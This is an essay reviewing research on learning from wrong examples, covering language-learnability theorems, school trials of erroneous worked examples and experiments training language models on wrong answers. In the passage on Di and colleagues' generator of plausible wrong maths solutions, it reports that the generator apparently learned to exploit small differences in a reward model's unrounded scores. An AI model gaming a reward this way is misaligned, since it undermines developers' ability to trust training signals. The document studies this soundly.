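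Gold's work grew out of a claim that infants learn grammar without anyone telling them which sentences are wrong. Researchers still dispute that claim. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites Marcus (1993) for it and Chouinard and Clark (2003) for evidence that parents do supply negative examples. If the claim is right, correct examples must be enough for children, either because human languages form a restricted enough class or because children bring enough assumptions of their own.

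### Producing valid answers

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that correct examples are enough if the learner only has to produce valid strings. Their algorithm arranges candidate languages in a chain, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from the smallest. If the real language is in the chain, it contains the smallest candidate, so every string produced is valid.

This caution limits variety, because the smallest candidate may leave out much of the real language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could eventually produce every unseen valid string and nothing invalid. They proved that if correct examples are not enough to identify the languages on a list, they are not enough to generate them this fully either. The proof covers any generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do.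 Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also found that the trade-off between validity and breadth is inherent. Adding labelled wrong examples removes the trade-off for every countable list, because the learner can use Gold's method to identify the language and then generate all of it.

A model may not need so much breadth. A maths problem can have millions of valid written solutions, but a user usually wants only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues proved in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) that correct answers alone can teach a learner to answer nearly as well as the person or system that supplied them. The number of examples the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules for what counts as correct, and doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. This is probably the best theoretical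 case for training without wrong examples.

This result doesn't show that ordinary SFT works, though, because Joshi and colleagues use a different learning method. They show that SFT's aim, choosing the model that makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail in their setting. The logarithm could also be as large as 32 billion if the rule for correctness is itself a neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters.

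### Recognising wrong answers

Correct examples do worse when the learner has to recognise errors. Karbasi and colleagues studied a detector that must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. They proved that a detector trained only on true statements can do this for a list of candidate languages if and only if a learner can identify the correct language in that list from correct examples. The hard case is a model that produces every true statement and some false ones, because no true statement can reveal its errors. With labelled false statements, detection is possible for any countable list. The detector treats the model as free of errors until it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce.

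In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) analyze how many examples a learner needs to choose a checker for step-by-step solutions from a known set of candidates. If each training solution comes with a label and the position of its first error, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the learner sees only one random correct solution to each problem, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. For a thousand candidates, these are about 7 and about 1,000, multiplied by factors that depend on the accuracy required.

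The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first checker only has to be accurate on solutions like those in its training data, while the second must never accept a faulty solution to any problem. Balcan and colleagues also found that learning from correct solutions is much more efficient if the overlap of any two candidate rules is itself a candidate. "And" rules have this property, which is why the learner at the venue learned so easily. The learner also doesn't need labelled errors if it receives a complete list of the acceptable solutions to each training problem, because it can treat any step that departs from the list as wrong.

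Karbasi and colleagues argue that their results help explain why human feedback has been so useful in training language models. The results support the general idea, but they assume that statements divide cleanly into true and false, that computing time is unlimited and that labels are never wrong. They also assume that every false statement eventually appears with its label, and no company can collect feedback on that scale. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many wrong examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are mistaken.

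The theorems on generation and detection also don't require wrong examples to be near misses, since the stream contains all wrong examples, near and far. But correct examples can't rule out a candidate that contains the whole real language and something extra. Only a wrong example from the extra part can do that, and if that part is small, a wrong example picked at random will probably fall outside it.

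Mistaken labels can change which kind of data is better. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of one valid and one invalid item. Unlike in a preference pair, nothing marks which is which. With clean data, a learner can identify fewer classes of languages from these pairs than from correct examples. For instance, if the only candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, a single correct example shows which is correct, but the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on fit both.

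Errors in the data can reverse the order. In one class of languages, each language contains every string but one. If a single supposedly correct example may be wrong, the stream can include every string, whichever one is missing from the language, so the learner cannot identify the missing string. In the paired data, every uncorrupted pair must contain the missing string, because it is the only invalid one. The learner can therefore identify it by looking for the string that keeps appearing, even if any finite number of the pairs are corrupt.

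## What students learn from wrong solutions

The learners in Gold's and Angluin's theorems start with a list of candidate rules and never forget an example. School students forget many examples, and they often already believe a wrong rule. A common one is that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. Education researchers have tested whether wrong solutions help students give up such rules, mostly with erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing an error that students have to find, explain or correct.

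To find out whether wrong solutions teach something that right ones don't, researchers have to compare students who study wrong solutions with students who study right ones. If students who study wrong solutions do better than students who only solve problems, the wrong solutions may have helped, but right solutions might have helped just as much.

### Three trials with decimals

*Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* (Isotani, Adams and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of teaching decimals to 255 students in grades 6 to 8 (about 11 to 14 years old) with a web-based system. Some students worked with erroneous examples, some studied correct worked examples, and the rest solved problems with partial support. The students improved overall, but those with erroneous examples did no better than the others. Misconceptions became less common over the lesson, especially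 among students who saw correct solutions.

Isotani and colleagues thought that erroneous examples might be less effective than they had hoped. They also suspected that their lesson had presented the errors badly, or that the method worked better in laboratories than in classrooms, and they began redesigning the lesson.

Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, got better results with 208 middle-school students. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional student's mistakes, which came from common misconceptions about decimals. The other group solved corresponding problems and received feedback. The groups did not differ significantly on a test straight after the lesson, but on another test a week later, the erroneous-example group scored higher (*d* = 0.62). Here *d* is the difference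 between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.62 means that the average student in the erroneous-example group outscored about 73% of the other group.

In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the experiment with 390 students. Again the groups did about equally well at first, and the erroneous-example group was ahead a week later. This time the difference was *d* = 0.33, enough for the average student in that group to outscore about 63% of the other group. Students in the problem-solving group also had to explain their solutions, so explaining alone can't account for the difference.

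The delayed advantage looks fairly solid, although both trials that found it came from largely the same team. Both compared erroneous examples with problem solving and had no group that studied correct solutions, so they can't show that the errors were necessary. *Adapterrex* (2009), the US Institute of Education Sciences' record of the grant behind this work, describes a plan in which every control group would see only correct worked examples. The 2011 trial had such a group and found no advantage for errors.

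Students who solve problems with feedback also see wrong examples. Each time they learn that their answer is wrong, they see a labelled error that was tempting enough to make. The erroneous-example group had to correct the errors it saw, which is a kind of problem solving. So these trials mostly compared learning from other people's mistakes with learning from one's own.

In *Refuting Misconceptions*, Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing other people's mistakes helps students who already get feedback on their own. They gave 75 undergraduates a computer tutor for fraction arithmetic. The tutor also showed 39 of them erroneous examples such as 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8, where someone has added the tops and the bottoms separately. Both groups improved, and their gains didn't differ significantly.

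### Wrong solutions against right ones

In 2002 the psychologist Robert Siegler reported that children learned more about mathematical equality if they explained wrong answers as well as right ones than if they explained only right ones. The problems were of the form 3 + 4 + 5 = ? + 5, where a child who thinks the equals sign means "now write the total" will answer 12 instead of 7. LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation*, a page from a learning-research centre, describes this result and a later one by Siegler and Zhe Chen that also favoured including wrong answers.

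*The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (Durkin, 2009) found the same for decimals. Durkin randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students either to compare a correct example with an incorrect one or to compare two correct examples. Those who saw incorrect examples learned correct procedures and remembered key concepts better. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published this experiment in 2012. It is probably the cleanest result in favour of wrong solutions, because both groups made comparisons and only one saw errors.

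This result did not hold in a larger trial. Durkin (2012), in *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, randomly assigned 342 students of the same ages to three groups. One group compared correct and incorrect examples side by side, another studied both kinds one after another, and the third studied only correct examples one after another. The students worked in pairs for about two hours. Overall, the groups did not differ in their grasp of concepts or procedures, or in how often they made errors that misconceptions produce. About 36% of students were still highly confident when making errors afterwards. Durkin suggests trying again with more guidance from instructors.

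The trial closest to Winston's careful pairs is on quadratic equations. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, analysed data from 206 students, most of them eighth graders, in eleven algebra classes at one school in the American Midwest. Each student was randomly assigned to one of four groups and completed four worksheets over several weeks. One of the problems was *x*² + 8*x* − 48 = 0, which students can solve by finding two numbers that multiply to −48 and add to 8. The worksheets attributed the solutions to a fictional student named Himanshu.

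| Group | Numbers in the solution shown | What students had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 12 and −4 | Explain why Himanshu used 12 and −4 |
| Displayed error | 24 and −2 | Explain why he can't use 24 and −2 |
| Potential error | 12 and −4 | Explain why he can't use 24 and −2 instead |
| Problem solving | No solution shown | Solve the equation |

The wrong pair is a near miss because it also multiplies to −48, although it adds up to 22. The potential-error group is useful because its students had to think about the mistake without seeing it in a solution.

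All three groups that studied solutions beat the problem-solving group on a test about features of quadratic equations, such as how the number in front of *x*² changes the graph. On a test of solving equations, only the displayed-error group beat the problem-solving group. But the displayed-error group did not differ significantly from the other two groups that studied solutions, so the trial doesn't show that wrong solutions taught equation solving better than right ones, although the paper's abstract and discussion sometimes read as if it did.

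Another reason for caution is that almost a quarter of the final tests were missing because of absences, weather and other ordinary disruptions. The problem-solving group also received no systematic feedback and no prompts to explain, so it was a weaker comparison than the one in the decimal trials.

*Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) gives some support to showing both kinds of solution. The students, in grades 4 to 11, had each just got a fraction problem wrong. Those who then studied a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions did better than those who studied only one kind. However, the analysis pooled students who saw only correct solutions with students who saw only incorrect ones, so the mixture may have beaten only the latter. And students who simply solved problems and received corrective feedback did as well as those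 who studied the mixture. (The abstract gives a total of 130 students, but its group sizes add up to 140.)

### What the reviews found

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effects from 55 studies. Worked examples of all kinds improved mathematics performance by an average of *g* = 0.48, where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. The University of Delaware describes this as a rise of 18 percentile points. Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than those that used incorrect examples, whether alone or mixed with correct ones.

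This is evidence against the idea that wrong solutions have a special advantage, but not strong evidence. The studies differed in much more than the kind of example, including the students, the topic and the comparison group. An earlier stage of the same project, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), covered 40 articles instead of 43 and, unlike the later analysis, found no significant difference by type of example. Only seven of the 40 used incorrect examples, so adding or removing a few could easily change the result.

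*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers on learning from wrong solutions. It found a significant but weak benefit of *g* = 0.136, which would move an average student up by about five percentile points. This average includes comparisons with both correct examples and problem solving, so the advantage over correct examples alone could be larger, smaller or zero.

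An effect that small would explain much of the disagreement between trials. Without adjusting for earlier scores, a trial with two equal groups needs about 1,700 students to have an 80% chance of detecting *g* = 0.136. The largest decimal trial had 390. Durkin's trial with 74 students had that chance only for effects of about 0.65 or larger. Small trials will usually miss a weak effect and tend to overestimate it when they do detect it, so the results that showed no difference don't prove that right and wrong solutions are equally good.

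The two meta-analyses also seem to disagree about explanations. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when students also had to explain them. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when students either had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Both findings could be right. Students can copy the method in a correct solution without explaining it, so having to explain it may waste time. A wrong solution gives them no correct method to copy, so they learn very little from it unless they understand the error. This explanation is a guess, because neither meta-analysis tested it, but it fits what wrong solutions can teach in principle.

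### Why a wrong solution might help

One explanation is that wrong solutions weaken misconceptions. According to Siegler's theory of "overlapping waves", a child knows several strategies for a kind of problem at once, and these compete each time the child meets that kind of problem. As LearnLab describes the theory, the child must both weaken the wrong strategy and strengthen the right one to improve. Wrong solutions could directly weaken the wrong strategy, while correct solutions strengthen the right one.

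The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because correct solutions also reduce misconceptions. Barbieri and Silla counted how often students made the 41 conceptual errors that the worksheets targeted. Compared with problem solving, the standardised reduction was 0.275 for students who saw errors and 0.244 for those who saw only correct solutions, which is hardly a difference. It was 0.187 for students who saw a correct solution and had to think about a possible error. The decimal trial of 2011 found the clearest drop in misconceptions among students who studied correct solutions. Strengthening the right strategy may be enough to make students use it instead of the wrong one.

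In these counts, students who studied errors made fewer of them than students who only solved problems, which should also reassure teachers who worry that students will copy the errors they see. Labeling the errors and asking students to explain them probably matter. Rittle-Johnson, who reviewed 85 studies of self-explanation, told Loewus (2016) that children who explain their own thinking without guidance can spend their time "essentially justifying stuff that's wrong". She advised having them explain answers they know to be right or wrong.

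Another explanation is that a wrong solution directs attention to the feature that decides whether a solution works. A student who looks at 12 and −4 may not notice that the sum matters as well as the product, but this is hard to miss when explaining why 24 and −2 won't do. Barbieri and Silla looked for evidence of this in what students wrote. Those who saw errors wrote slightly more about the steps of the procedure, and students who wrote more about the steps tended to solve more equations afterwards. But this extra attention to steps accounted for only a small part of the benefit of seeing errors, and the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

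In Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's study, students who saw both right and wrong examples talked more about correct concepts than those who saw only right ones, and students who talked more about correct concepts learned procedures better. This suggests that errors can help mainly by getting students to think about correct ideas.

Explaining may also be what helps, and the error may just give students a reason to do it. Siegler, quoted in Mr Barton Maths' *Student Self-Explanations*, observes that people often accept that an answer is wrong without thinking about why, or about how to get a right one next time. Asking for an explanation makes them look for one. Rittle-Johnson (2006) separated the effects of explanation and instruction in an experiment with 85 children. Those who explained answers were better at transferring their learning to new problems, whether or not they had also received instruction.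 However, they did not improve more on a measure of conceptual knowledge, so explaining seems to have helped them use the procedure more flexibly without necessarily making the ideas behind it clearer.

Wrong solutions more reliably help students recognise errors. Tobias Heemsoth and Aiso Heinze taught fractions to 195 sixth graders over eleven lessons and asked them to reflect on either correct or incorrect solutions. Those who saw incorrect solutions learned more about which strategies don't work, which education researchers call negative knowledge. But this gain did not explain any effect the wrong solutions had on students' knowledge of fractions. In the 2014 decimal trial, Adams and colleagues found that students who had worked with errors were also better at judging whether their own test answers were right (*d* = 0.49). This fits the theoretical results, in which correct examples were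 a better basis for producing valid answers than for recognising errors.

### Who can use a wrong solution

Studying an erroneous example takes much more working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, than studying a correct solution. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues list what the student has to do: recall the correct steps and keep them in mind, find the step that departs from them, explain why it is wrong, and replace it. According to *Erroneous examples versus problem solving* (Adams, Durkin and colleagues, 2012), correct worked examples are thought to help because they show students the steps and free up working memory for understanding them.

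Students who already know the correct steps well should find this easier. Indeed, Heemsoth and Heinze found that only the more advanced students learned more about fractions from incorrect solutions, while students who knew little learned more from correct ones. In a 2007 study, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl asked university students to explain correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. According to Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, students with more prior knowledge benefited from the errors, while those with less benefited only if the researchers highlighted them.

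The highlighting in Große and Renkl's study only showed students where to look, without teaching them any new mathematics. Without it, a weaker student had to compare every step with a correct solution they could not reliably produce. Winston's program had the same difficulty when matching the parts of an unfamiliar scene to its model of an arch.

Other trials don't fit this pattern. The decimal trials of 2014 and 2015 found that erroneous examples helped students with little prior knowledge about as much as those with more. Barbieri and Booth reported in 2016 that incorrect solutions were especially helpful for algebra students who knew less. But *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), an official review by the What Works Clearinghouse, counts just 81 students in that study and accepts it only "with reservations" because so many dropped out.

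The results may differ because some students received more help than others. The decimal tutors told students at once whether their corrections were right, and prompted them at each stage. Robin Stark and colleagues found in 2011 that medical students with little prior knowledge could learn from wrong diagnoses if they received detailed feedback. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues note that, apart from Stark's, the studies in which prior knowledge mattered used pencil and paper. Feedback may make up for a lack of prior knowledge, which would explain most of the differences between these results. *UMPI's Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, reports that Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer's 2025 review of 40 studies similarly found that the benefits depended on prompts and feedback, the difficulty of the task and what the student already knew.

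Students who see the right and wrong solutions side by side don't have to remember the correct steps, which should reduce their mental load. The blog Learning and the Brain describes an experiment in which fifth graders learned most when they saw both kinds of answer and were told to compare them. But in Durkin's trial with 342 students, those who rarely made misconception errors at the start learned procedures better when they saw the solutions one after another, possibly because two solutions at once are a lot to read.

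Wrong solutions are also less pleasant to work with. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, estimated students' moods from their recorded actions in an earlier decimal trial. As the researchers had predicted, students working with errors were more confused and frustrated. The more confused and frustrated students did worse on both later tests, although the researchers had expected confusion to lead to better learning. Richey and colleagues conclude that students learned from the errors despite the confusion.

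### Conditions that fit the results

Students seem most likely to learn from a wrong solution when it contains a mistake they might make themselves. The decimal trials with delayed benefits used common misconceptions for this reason. But none of the trials described here compared tempting errors with unlikely ones, so this is more an assumption of the research than a finding. For a language model, the equivalent of a tempting error is a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability, which developers can measure before they train on it.

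Große and Renkl's experiment showed that students with little knowledge also need to know where the error is. An ordinary preference pair records which answer is worse but not where it goes wrong. Developers can add that information by marking the faulty step, but a person or program has to find it first.

The children Siegler studied also had to explain why wrong answers were wrong, and Alemdag and colleagues found larger benefits when students gave or received such explanations. Training by gradient steps has no obvious counterpart to this. A DPO step changes the relative probability of two answers, but the model doesn't write down a reason for the difference or check whether a reason would apply to other problems. Developers can train a model on written explanations, but someone has to supply that extra correct text, and the model may then be learning from it rather than from the wrong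 answer.

Having a correct solution to refer to also seems to help. Students in the 2024 fraction trial did better with both kinds of solution than with only one. In Durkin's trial with 74 students, those who saw wrong examples had right ones to compare them with. The displayed-error group in the algebra trial managed without correct solutions on their worksheets, but their teachers had usually taught the whole class the methods beforehand. A preference pair can include a correct answer, although a flawed pair by definition may not. Even when a pair includes one, the model processes the two answers separately, and the comparison happens only when the loss subtracts one result from the other.

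Heemsoth and Heinze's results suggest that learners also need enough knowledge to make sense of the error, or enough feedback to make up for not having it. A model's ability before training is a reasonable counterpart to prior knowledge. But weak students struggle partly because they have to keep the correct steps in mind while they search for the wrong one, and a gradient step doesn't require this. So the trials in which errors overwhelmed novices give little reason to expect the same problem in a weak model, though it may have others.

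The best-replicated benefit of studying wrong solutions is also the hardest to carry over to language models. In the decimal trials of 2014 and 2015, erroneous examples showed an advantage over problem solving only on the test a week later, perhaps because the extra effort made the learning last longer. A language model's parameters don't change after training, so any benefit would have to appear immediately.

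## Do language models learn more from plausible wrong answers?

None of the classroom trials compared plausible wrong answers with implausible ones. The comparison is easier with language models, because researchers can train copies of one model on different wrong answers to the same questions. They generally find that models learn more from the plausible ones. But the gains over training without wrong answers are often small, and in the experiment with the most striking gain, it isn't clear what the model learned.

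### One adapter for right answers and one for wrong

Hamdan and Yuret wanted to vary the numbers of right and wrong answers separately, which preference pairs don't allow. They gave one language model two adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers can train while leaving the rest of the model alone. The first adapter trained on questions with right answers and the second on questions with wrong answers. Both used the SFT formula, so the second adapter made wrong answers more likely. The combined model scores each option in a multiple-choice question by

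$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q),$$

where $p_{+}$ is the probability from the first adapter and $p_{-}$ the probability from the second. It picks the option with the highest score.

Here is an example with invented numbers, using the question about which substance is a compound. The first adapter gives "table salt" a log-probability of −2.0 and "salt water" −1.8, so on its own it would pick salt water. The second gives them −2.4 and −1.5. Subtracting the second adapter's log-probabilities from the first's gives scores of 0.4 for table salt and −0.3 for salt water, so the model correctly picks table salt.

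Hamdan and Yuret tested three models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
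| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of Mistral-7B's improvement on ARC came suddenly. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took eight extra training steps, added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one. The right answers were hardly needed, since accuracy rose in much the same way when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first adapter with the untrained model.

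Accuracy also rose more when the wrong answers were more plausible. Training the second adapter on wrong options from the same question, such as "salt water", produced the 81.2% accuracy. Wrong options from other ARC questions helped less. Random HellaSwag endings helped least, but still raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66.3% from training on right answers alone.

Training one adapter on right answers made right answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of tempting wrong answers. Training the other on wrong answers made tempting wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely, even though its training data contained no right answers. Hamdan and Yuret think the model's existing knowledge of science had been hidden because other plausible answers also had high probabilities.

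### Science knowledge or distractor style?

Another explanation is that the second adapter learned how test writers word distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Distractors might be vaguer or shorter than right answers. An adapter that learned these patterns could recognise new distractors from the same test without using any science. This would also explain the sudden jump, since a few hundred examples may be enough to learn a style.

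This explanation could account for the HellaSwag scores. Rowan Zellers and colleagues created the test in 2019 by taking the right endings from human-written text and generating the wrong ones with a language model. They filtered out wrong endings that the classifiers of the time could detect, but a newer model might detect some that they missed. An adapter trained on thousands of wrong endings could therefore have learned to detect machine-written text, which would help it a great deal on this test and very little elsewhere.

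The gain from unrelated text is evidence against this. HellaSwag endings can't teach an adapter how ARC distractors are worded, yet they account for about 4 of the 15 points the second adapter added. This may be because an adapter trained on answers unrelated to the questions learns to ignore the questions. Its probabilities would then mostly reflect how common a phrase is, and subtracting them would remove the model's bias towards common phrases. That would be useful, but it has little to do with learning from mistakes.

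Wrong options from other ARC questions have the usual style of ARC distractors but don't fit the question. They taught the model less than the question's own distractors did, so the wording of isolated phrases can't explain everything the model learned. The adapter might still have learned something subtler, such as how distractors echo the wording of their questions.

Hamdan and Yuret did not run either of two controls that could test whether style explains the result. The simpler one is to hide the questions and score the options alone. If the two adapters still did much better than guessing, style would explain at least part of the result. The better one is to train and test the model on questions in which every option is the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. An option's wording would then not reveal whether it is correct, so any gain would have to come from how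 the option relates to the question.

Even if Hamdan and Yuret's explanation is right, their result is about recognising wrong answers, which is also where wrong examples have their clearest advantage in the theory of learning from examples. They acknowledge that their two-adapter model cannot easily write its own answers.

### How tempting should a wrong answer be?

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) comes closer to isolating plausibility, using models that fill gaps in computer code. The researchers sorted wrong completions by how often they fooled models, then built easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 examples each, with the same mix of error types and programming languages. Models trained on the easy set filled the gap exactly right 32.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the medium set and 37.7% for the hard set.

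Wrong answers that sometimes fool models were clearly better than ones that rarely do, but making them even harder added almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from errors in import statements, which load other code. For the other three error types, the hard set made the models' completions slightly less similar to the right code than the medium set did. This may be likelihood displacement, in which the right answer becomes less probable.

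*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested something nearer to Winston's idea, though with a model that compares texts rather than writing them. The model had to learn which texts express the same opinion. An easy wrong example shared few words with the original text, while a hard one kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. A hard correct example kept the opinion but changed the words.

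With easy correct and easy wrong examples, the model got 71.1% of hard cases right. Using hard correct examples raised this to 74.1%, using hard wrong ones raised it to 78.9%, and using both raised it to 79.9%. As at the music venue, the model learned most from varied correct examples combined with close wrong ones. Part of the gain may come from practising on the kind of case in the test, since hard wrong examples had a much smaller advantage on a second measure, where they improved results by 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for hard correct ones.

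### Training a model to make convincing mistakes

Unlike multiple-choice questions, maths problems with long solutions don't come with plausible wrong answers. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plausible wrong solutions.

They first trained a reward model, a program that scores solutions, on pairs of right and wrong answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a generator, which started out as the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the usual reward turned round:

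- A badly formatted solution earns −1.
- A well-formatted solution with the right answer earns between 0 and 0.5, depending on how another model rates its reasoning.
- A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earns between 1 and 2. Up to half a point of this depends on the reward model's score and up to half a point on the rating of the reasoning.

The generator therefore gets the highest reward for writing a solution that looks right but ends in the wrong answer. In one example, the reward model gave the generator's wrong solution a score of 3.34, a correct solution 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

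Di and colleagues used these solutions as rejected answers in DPO. The chosen answers were correct solutions from the model they wanted to improve, which had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared this method with DPO on ordinary wrong solutions, DPO on wrong solutions from a generator judged only by a language model, and SFT on wrong reasoning. The table gives the mean of their seven benchmark scores, recalculated from the individual results.

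| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| RL, then SFT on wrong reasoning | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
| RL, then DPO with solutions from the judge-only generator | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

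Training with plausible wrong solutions gave the best results for all three models, but it improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that figure matches a different comparison, the gap between plausible wrong solutions and SFT on wrong reasoning for the 7B model. The paper's averages are also too low, because each is the sum of seven scores divided by eight.

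These gains are small and could be noise. For the 7B model, four scores rose and three fell. One of the larger improvements was on the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from 11.00 to 14.67, which is about one more of the competition's 30 problems solved.

Comparing plausible wrong solutions with ordinary wrong ones is a better test of plausibility, and the plausible ones had a larger advantage here, at 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points. But after training on ordinary wrong solutions, both the 3B model and the Llama model scored 21.2% on GPQA, a four-option science test. Guessing would get 25%, so the training may have damaged the way these models give their answers. Without GPQA, Llama did slightly better after training on ordinary wrong solutions than on plausible ones.

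Di and colleagues also removed parts of the generator's reward and trained the original 7B model, which had not had reinforcement learning, on the generator's outputs. The model averaged 33.3 on five maths benchmarks before this training and 34.5 after training with the full method. Dropping the format check lowered the average to 31.5. When the generator no longer had to get the answer wrong, the average fell to 27.0, probably because DPO was now rejecting some correct solutions. Winston's program also depended on correct labels.

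Dropping the reward model's score gave 32.3, so plausibility seems to matter. But keeping the score without rounding it into coarse steps also gave 32.3. Di and colleagues think the generator learned to exploit small differences in the unrounded score. If so, the method depends heavily on how hard the reward model is to exploit.

Di and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. It picked the right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1 and 48.5% for the untrained model it was built from. This is respectable, but the reward model was still wrong on nearly one pair in five. They also used its scores to show that their wrong solutions resembled correct ones in quality, even though the generator had been trained to score highly on that same reward model.

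A plausible wrong solution also need not be a near miss, because the generator writes a whole solution, which may share nothing with the chosen one except the problem. An AI model classified the errors in these solutions as mostly false facts and misapplied theorems, whereas ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty reasoning. Training on plausible wrong solutions might teach a model to check the theorems it uses, but pairing one with the chosen solution doesn't isolate the false step in the way that touching posts isolated one feature of an arch.

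### Imitating wrong reasoning

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on wrong answers could make models better, especially on subjects outside the training data. Setlur and colleagues had warned that it would probably encourage more errors. Tian, Ma and colleagues collected step-by-step solutions from Qwen3-8B and sorted them by whether the final answer matched the answer key. They trained some models only on the right solutions and others only on the same number of wrong ones.

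Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5 on maths benchmarks whether it was trained on right or wrong maths solutions. On general reasoning tests, its average rose from 44.5 before training to 51.4 with right solutions and 66.2 with wrong ones. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions contain many valid steps and more varied reasoning, which keeps the model from overfitting to a few standard methods. Models trained on wrong solutions also spread their probability more evenly over possible next words and wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often.

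Many of the solutions marked wrong may not have been wrong, though. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in the maths set, and it put 2,599 of 3,660 under "evaluation system", a category for mistakes in the answer key or in reading the model's answer. If these labels are right, about 71% of these solutions contained no known error. The main difference between them and the solutions marked right may be that they came from harder or more unusual problems.

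The other training set, from the general-knowledge test MMLU, is cleaner, with 23% of solutions in that category. The advantage of wrong solutions was smaller there. The three smaller models scored 3.0 to 4.3 points higher in maths after training on wrong MMLU solutions than after training on right ones, but the two largest did not score higher.

Some of the scores may also measure whether a model answers in the expected format. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a similar test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score far higher than 0.5%, so the model was probably giving answers that the grading program couldn't read.

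Later results are mixed. Di and colleagues applied SFT on wrong reasoning to three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and all three scored lower on maths. The average across the two benchmarks outside maths rose for two models and fell for the third, which partly supports Tian and colleagues. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on problems paired with varied approaches, all leading to wrong answers, then applied reinforcement learning. The model did worse on all six benchmarks than one that had skipped the first stage, and adding more wrong approaches per problem didn't help. These solutions were wrong by design, which could explain the conflict with Tian and colleagues' results if most of the solutions in their maths set were actually right.

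### Penalising failed attempts

Reinforcement learning instead makes wrong attempts less likely. Zhu and colleagues, who used penalties to bring out unused reasoning ability in Qwen3-4B, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its right attempts, on only its wrong attempts, and on both with a standard method called PPO.

| Problems solved on MATH | In one try | At least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
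| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Rewarding right attempts made the model concentrate on a few solutions and lose some it could previously find. Penalising wrong attempts avoided this loss and improved single-attempt accuracy slightly more than rewarding right ones did.

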